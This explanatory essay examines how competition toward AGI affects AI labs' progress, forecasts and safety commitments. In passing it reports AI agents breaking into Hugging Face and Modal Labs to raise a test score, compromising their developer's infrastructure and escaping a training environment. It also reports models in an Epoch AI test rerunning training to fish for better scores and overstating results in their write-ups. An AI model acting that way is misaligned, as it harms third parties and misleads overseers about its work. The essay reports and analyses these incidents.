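Companies that fear their rivals have a reason to publish less. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue that labs may increasingly keep their best systems for internal use, because a lab that automates its own research can pull further ahead of its competitors. Secrecy can help that lab while slowing everyone else. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI would have had to discover it independently or use something worse.

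Secrecy also makes labs repeat one another's experiments, though the repetition isn't entirely wasted. Suppose three labs are looking for the same new technique and each has an independent 50% chance of finding it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Tripling the effort therefore makes a discovery only 1.75 times as likely, and the labs that failed may still have to look for the technique the following year.

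Competition also divides the chips among labs. If four equal labs pooled theirs, they could train a model with four times the compute each could use alone. At fivefold growth a year, that would put them about ten months ahead. Dividing the chips causes this delay only once, but the time saved by faster spending grows each year. In the earlier example, faster spending had saved more than ten months by the time compute had grown a hundredfold. If rivalry had raised budgets only slightly, the delay could easily have exceeded the time saved.

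Meta's hiring in 2025 and the startups founded by former OpenAI leaders broke up teams that had worked together for years. But researchers who leave take what they know with them, which undoes some of the labs' secrecy. These moves may delay the lab that loses people more than they delay the field.

Accidents can also delay AI development. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra again because of the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week in the training work the company tracked. Researchers used the freed machines for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restrictions slowed Astra but hardly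 reduced the total amount of training. OpenAI did not blame competition for the incident, so it is evidence that an accident can delay one model, but not that racing caused the delay.

### Automating the researchers

AI that could do AI research would make progress depend less on scarce human experts. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected systems that could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported.

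On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first target. It used "intern" to mean a system that people can direct to complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an expert a few days. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the full researcher, still due by March 2028, would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

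OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the tenth who used it most were using more than $7,000 worth. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

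OpenAI set this target, defined it and judged whether it had been met, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. The figures are also a better measure of how much researchers use agents than of discoveries. OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but it had far more computing power than a year earlier, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. It cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these numbers, because work that agents cannot do becomes the bottleneck.

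Because of that bottleneck, research would go only twice as fast if AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. The argument that the first company to reach AGI would gain a permanent lead depends on speed-ups of that size.

OpenAI's rivals have talked about similar dates without making the same kind of commitment. At the Berkeley conference, DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba both said recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027 or 2028, but they were giving personal expectations. Anthropic made an official forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected what it calls "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast concerned general ability rather than research. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic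 predicting AGI by early 2027?* said Anthropic was apparently the only AI company with an official AGI timeline, and expressed scepticism about it.

An independent test in October 2026 found that AI was still a long way from replacing researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would do as well as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results.

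OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were, so a person would have had to check everything.

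Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, but Owen and Bye think it mostly relied on memory. This suggests that the models also struggle to carry out ideas they don't have to invent.

This was a single problem, and the researchers noted that recent models did far better than models would have done a year before. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because an intern who can complete assigned tasks may be unable to run a research project. But they make the March 2028 target look much harder than the first target.

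### The dates companies announce

Stix and colleagues list the companies' early 2025 forecasts for AGI as 2026–2027 for Anthropic, before 2029 for OpenAI, 2029 for Nvidia and 2030 for Google DeepMind. If companies had simply matched their rivals' dates, the forecasts should have been closer together. But all four put AGI within about five years, which could reflect shared evidence as well as shared incentives.

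Demis Hassabis has since moved his AGI forecast from the early 2030s to 2028 or 2029. In March 2025 he expected many of the abilities needed for AGI to emerge over the next five to ten years, according to CNBC's *Human-level AI will be here in 5 to 10 years, DeepMind CEO says*. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'*. He still defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, so the earlier date does not come from an easier definition.

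His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has barely changed his forecast in fifteen years. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2028. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The two targets may differ, but Legg chose his date when DeepMind was a tiny company with almost no competitors, so the later race cannot explain that date.

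Competition could have led Hassabis to shorten his timeline, but so could AI's results, which would have given even someone with no product to promote good reason to do the same. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had underestimated its speed. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI's model did it in September 2026.

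Forecasters got some things right. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was 40% for FrontierMath, close to the actual 40.7%, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasters seem to have done better over short periods, before small errors about the rate of progress could build up.

Company leaders did better, and Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that someone who took what they predicted for the next six months and expected it in six to 18 months instead would have done well. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that short timelines are only promotion. If executives had picked dates just to impress investors, their forecasts should not have been more accurate than those of people with nothing to sell.

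However, their forecasts tended to be too early, which is the error that promotion would produce, and taking up to three times as long as forecast is a small delay only when the forecast is short. If Todd's rule applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI might take as long as nine. The rule comes from predictions that have already come due, so it may not apply to AGI.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By August it had marked as missed Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site chooses prominent predictions and counts a late success as a failure, so it is a poor measure of typical accuracy. But its verdicts fit Todd's finding that executives expect things too soon.

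The executives may also believe their forecasts because of who chooses to work at AI companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. The leaders of AI companies would then have shorter timelines than academics even if they had no better evidence and never exaggerated.

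A sincere forecast can still change when superintelligence arrives. Zuckerberg used the possibility of superintelligence within three years to justify building data centers early. If he is right about what that computing power can do, his forecast will have helped bring superintelligence sooner. If he is wrong, Meta will have spent the money anyway, and its rivals may have spent more to keep up.

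## Does sharing the goal weaken safety work?

Safety work takes time, researchers and computing power that a lab could spend on its next model. A lab without rivals can keep testing until it is satisfied, but a lab whose rivals are building the same thing may fall behind if it waits, and may doubt that waiting would protect anyone. Critics fear a "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts its precautions because others have cut theirs. In a "race to the top", companies would copy one another's precautions instead.

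### Buying speed with risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical model of the race to the bottom two years before OpenAI existed. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

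A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders, who feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, presumably had an *e* closer to 1.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by cutting safety, but if it is large, the most skilled team usually wins even if its rivals cut safety.

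Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know.

- If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

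When a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

The first formula comes from weighing the effects of a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to the team than a rival's win. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain, ε*se*/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = µ/(*en*).

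The third formula comes from the runner-up's choice. If the leader were any more careful than Δ/*e*, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting safety and would consider the extra risk worth taking.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and there is no danger. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses 1.5/2 = 0.75, wins, and has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team's lead is 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

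Other pairs of capabilities give other results. Averaged over all of them, the chance of disaster is zero when the teams know nothing. When they know only their own capabilities, it is

(*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ / ((*n* + 1)µⁿ) = 4/12, or 33%.

When they know everyone's, it is

1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) = 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42%.

The table gives the average chance of disaster for this case and some variations, calculated from the model's formulas.

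| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving enmity roughly halves the danger in the original case, because a team that doesn't mind losing has less reason to take risks. Adding teams greatly increases the danger. With five teams that know nothing, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness, but cutting safety raises its chance of winning as much as before.

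More teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capabilities. At µ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

### What an announcement gives away

The model's most surprising result is that the race is always safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. Two bitter rivals are also usually in more danger if they know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

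Announcing a goal is not necessarily dangerous in the same way, because a company that says it is aiming at AGI reveals little about how close it is. In the model, its announcement would matter if it brought in more teams or made the existing ones more hostile. Labs also release models, publish benchmark scores and claim to have automated some research, all of which reveal much more about their capability.

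Whether such news makes a race more dangerous depends on how close the race is. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4 instead of 1.2, the leader would be 1.1 ahead, and knowing this would let it choose complete safety. If it knew only its own capability, it would still choose a safety level of 0.75. Leads in AI have usually been short, though, often only a few months.

Secrecy isn't an easy remedy either. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can interfere with building trust, which teams would need to agree to slow down. The teams in their model also know the range of possible capabilities, whereas real companies can badly misjudge one another. Elon Musk preferred to overestimate OpenAI's competitors, so hiding their progress probably wouldn't have calmed him.

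In this model, each team reduces the danger by being careful, whereas in Tan's preemption model holding back does not reduce it, because the rival deploys anyway. But Armstrong and his co-authors also make assumptions that favor pessimism: teams choose only once, precautions always slow a team down, and no customer, court or regulator ever punishes a careless team.

### Customers, courts and bystanders

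Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market first, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) attributes this to regulation, lawsuits and customers, which have made it expensive to sell unsafe products in older industries. The companies still compete, but their products have to meet a minimum safety standard.

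The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers, developers and regulators all struggle to judge how safe a model is. Many victims of an AI accident would not be customers, and the damage could be more than a company or its insurer could pay. If AI improved in a sudden leap, a company might gain such a large advantage that it could ignore customers' reactions.

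Without enough outside pressure, a company that cuts safety spending gains ground on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all made cuts, they are back in roughly their original positions, but with riskier products.

Askell and her co-authors reduce each company's decision to one inequality. Let *p* be the chance, in the company's view, that its rival will be careful. The company should be careful too if

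*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

A company's payoff is *a* if both it and its rival are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it is careless, and *d* if both are careless. With invented values of 8, 0, 10 and 3, carelessness gives each company a higher payoff whatever its rival does, even though both would get 8 instead of 3 if both were careful.

If customers punish a company for being less careful than its rival, *c* might fall from 10 to 6. The company should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful. If being careful alone also hurt the company less, so that *b* rose from 0 to 2, a chance above 33% would be enough. Companies can therefore make caution more attractive both by building trust and by changing what each stands to lose, while still competing on everything else.

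Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that companies that enter a market later often do better. If followers in AI can keep catching up within months, a lab loses less by testing for longer. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate if a rival breaks it.

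Competition can also make companies more careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews economic research on accidents and finds that the effect of competition depends largely on who gets hurt. If the victims are customers, safety is part of the product's quality. When customers can easily switch between similar products, companies may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than is efficient. Competition improves safety less when customers can't tell how safe a product is.

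If the victims are bystanders, competition is more likely to reduce care. Companies often have to pay for safety research in advance, and rivals may benefit from the results for free. A company may also expect a better return from other research. The evidence from industry is limited, however. Trout cites a study that found that concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

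AI labs have to deal with both kinds of accident. A company that sells coding agents will lose customers if the agents delete their files, so it has a commercial reason to prevent this. Its customers gain much less from a filter that stops someone else from making a biological weapon. So competition could make AI products more reliable while weakening protection against the disasters that Armstrong and his co-authors had in mind.

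Trout reaches a similar conclusion about frontier AI, describing an "existential race" for market share that unbalances research spending. Trout argues for a carefully designed insurance mandate and works for an AI insurance company, but says the company did not fund the research. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe that harms bystanders is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. A less severe version happened in 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

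### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company assesses and limits the most serious risks from its models. The 2025 version defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

When it introduced that version in April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

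A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI may prevent little harm by restricting its own model if anyone can already use a rival's unprotected one to plan a cyberattack. But a second unprotected model could still add to the danger, for example if it were cheaper or better at some part of the attack. OpenAI would also be judging how much danger its model adds while losing customers to the rival.

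OpenAI's promise to remain more protective is weaker than it sounds if it measures itself against the least careful company. If that company kept lowering its safeguards, the others could lower theirs too, always staying slightly more protective, until all of them were less careful than any had planned to be. The requirement to announce an adjustment helps, since outsiders would at least know about it.

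Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. It also came soon after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder. A race to the bottom would produce shorter reviews, but shorter reviews don't prove that one is happening. OpenAI's revised framework relied more on automated tests, backed up by in-depth reviews, and automation can save time without making testing worse. Whether testing got worse here would depend on what the shorter reviews missed.

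OpenAI's behavior in 2026 is harder to classify. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, OpenAI was tightening its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The new monitoring used about 20% more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

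That is a real disadvantage in the race, but a modest one. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so even if the overhead applied to a whole training run, it would set a lab back by only about six weeks.

On September 1, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This meant that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The classification required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model on September 3.

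The framework had some effect, because OpenAI applied its most serious label to its most important product and restricted work on the model in August. But OpenAI also chose the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it, and decided which safeguards were sufficient. It was also rewriting the framework that summer.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the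 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that unconditional promise. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

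Anthropic's own plans can differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. For a model that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further and show that even well-resourced attackers could not become significantly more dangerous by using or stealing such a model.

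Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says that "this situation has not yet arisen" but that it seems likely enough to prepare for.

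Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests were ambiguous, so the company often couldn't say whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" (Anthropic (2026)).

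These reasons are plausible, and only some of them concern rivals. A lab with no competitors would still have had trouble interpreting the biology tests. Anthropic could also have formally kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent. Still, it gave up a potentially very expensive commitment before any rival had forced it to, using much the same argument that had justified founding the company. If a careful lab must always stay at the frontier to do any good, it can justify matching almost any rival's pace.

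Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving highly capable models, which it defines as models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that seem to have helped double the rate of AI progress. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay as needed to match or exceed those safeguards.

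Anthropic's binding promise to pause does not cover the most difficult case, in which rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not promise to. The danger comes from close races. A leader with a comfortable margin can act safely, as in Armstrong and his co-authors' model.

Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's revision depends on other companies' stated goals. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards in response to a rival that released a dangerous model without ever mentioning AGI. The clause and the revision are evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments, but they suggest that the pressure comes more from rivals' models than from their goals. The shared goal contributes less directly, by encouraging more companies to build such models and making the reward for success seem larger.

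### Did safety commitments spread too?

Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a race to the top, and the first results were encouraging. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Like Anthropic's policy, both linked stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Both companies responded within eight months, whereas the largest technology companies took more than four and a half years to follow OpenAI's charter.

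Anthropic says its policy encouraged the other two, but it has an interest in saying so, and the dates don't prove it. Governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at a second summit in Seoul the following May. OpenAI had also set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence before Anthropic's policy came out. As with the AGI goal, it is difficult to tell whether the labs imitated one another or responded to the same causes.

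The shared goal may even have helped safety work, because a company that expects to build superhuman AI has a reason to prepare for catastrophes. Mistral's Arthur Mensch, who rejects AGI, also dismisses American executives' warnings of extreme risks. But belief in AGI has not been enough to make companies prepare. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 safety index, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces, graded seven companies on planning for existential risks. Anthropic received a D and Google DeepMind a D-minus. OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI failed.

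The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it probably grades the companies more harshly than they would grade themselves, but its ranking is still informative. DeepSeek had pursued AGI from the start but scored zero for existential safety. Meta and xAI had also adopted the goal without preparing much for its dangers.

Some commitments did lead to spending and technical work. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated the safeguards in May 2025, and some other companies introduced similar classifiers. This is the best evidence for a race to the top, because some rivals adopted a safeguard that costs money and does little for most customers.

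Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard that month, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees who could steal one made little difference. That argument may be right, and Anthropic did not cite competition. But the change shows how a company can keep a commitment partly by changing what the commitment requires.

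Exceptions to safety commitments spread between labs along with the safeguards. Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals had a precedent. By December 2026 OpenAI was also arguing that a lab holding back alone could lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wanted shared rules instead, as part of that year's wider calls for pacing.

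A safeguard that costs little can spread among labs without an agreement. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This promise supports a race to the top, but it doesn't extend to the expensive precautions that Armstrong and his co-authors worried about.

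Laws have made some of the voluntary practices harder to abandon. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and says that some of its internal practices go beyond them. Such laws begin to create the kind of minimum standard that Askell and her co-authors found in older industries, although requiring a company to publish a framework constrains it less than requiring it to meet a particular level of safety.

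Competition between countries could make that standard harder to raise. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race between the United States and China to AGI could weaken regulation and safety practices. They cite the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win.

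## Can a company step back once its rivals share the goal?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety.

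OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause, but it has not withdrawn it. When it restructured its business in October 2025, it agreed that the new for-profit company would publish the charter, a condition in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* therefore counts the "Stop and Assist" commitment as preserved. But a duty to publish the charter is weaker than a duty to follow it. The agreement lists changes that require the nonprofit's approval or advance notice to the attorney general, and amending the 2018 charter is not among them. Altman left the clause out of his April 2026 principles, writing only that OpenAI might need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

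By autumn 2026 the trigger looked close. Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, and Shane Legg thought a minimal version would more likely than not arrive before 2028. But their forecasts were for the whole field, and OpenAI could reply that no rival was ahead of it. If OpenAI had already reached AGI, as Greg Brockman believed, no rival could get there first. The clause also assumes a single front-runner. With Anthropic and Google both close, OpenAI would have to choose which one to help and judge for itself whether either was careful enough to deserve it.

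OpenAI has other ways to hold back. Under its agreement with California, the for-profit company's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. OpenAI therefore can't easily blame its shareholders if it fails to stop. The nonprofit's safety committee can also stop a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, though 80,000 Hours questions whether the committee's four members would have the will to do so.

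### Calls to slow down

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development (quoted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, but Fortune (2026) reported that it wanted a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms.

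OpenAI had published a different view the day before. It said that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In practice the two companies' positions were similar, since neither offered to slow down alone.

Some readers suspected a commercial motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. The blog post noted that a pause in development would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because it could keep selling its existing models.

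The argument became more concrete on July 21, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", the petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Altman said that OpenAI itself had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials, Axios reported. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

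Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in an essay on September 6. He recalled a night in 2023 when early results with reasoning models convinced him he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" (Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind*). He now thought that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where necessary, but that one company's restraint would not be enough.

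Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said neither was acting responsibly. Curi and colleagues reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

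Coxon could step back from the race much more easily than his employer could. One resignation has little effect on a large lab. But the labs adopted ambitious goals partly to attract researchers, so they would have a strong reason to slow down if those goals started driving many researchers away.

### A leader asks for restraint

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own call the following weekend in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had acted as a group, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions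 of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But current models show deception and other dangerous behavior, so he expected an extra year or two of alignment work to reduce the risk greatly. By pacing he meant that labs would keep training new models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would check the work.

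He proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

The essay is roughly the reverse of OpenAI's charter, because in it the head of a leading lab declared restraint instead of ambition. Rivals matched it in words almost at once, much faster than the large technology companies had followed the charter. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk had responded favorably by September 17, and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Hassabis also backed the call.

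But the speed does not prove that Amodei persuaded anyone. Altman had spoken of pacing in July, Pachocki had published his essay a week earlier, and Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that safety talks with Anthropic and Google had been under way for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). All these people had seen the Hugging Face breach, so they could have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, as the labs may have done with AGI. Amodei's essay may mainly have made it easier for them to agree in public.

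### After the endorsements

After an agent escaped a training environment in September, OpenAI suspended training and testing on its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause is stronger evidence than an endorsement because it delays a product. But OpenAI was responding to an accident in its own systems and might have paused without Amodei's essay.

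The labs kept releasing new models. Google released its four Gemini 4 models in October and November, and by mid-November OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5. The index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects as well as a professional would.

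Spending did not visibly slow either. In October, Alphabet and Amazon told investors to expect higher capital expenditure in 2027. In November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

The calls for restraint may still have been sincere. Amodei had said that progress would "still seem fast", and companies had started building the data centers and developing some of the models before September. A lab can also slow down in ways that outsiders don't see. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would slow releases but not necessarily research, because an unreleased model can still help build the next one.

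### Speed limits

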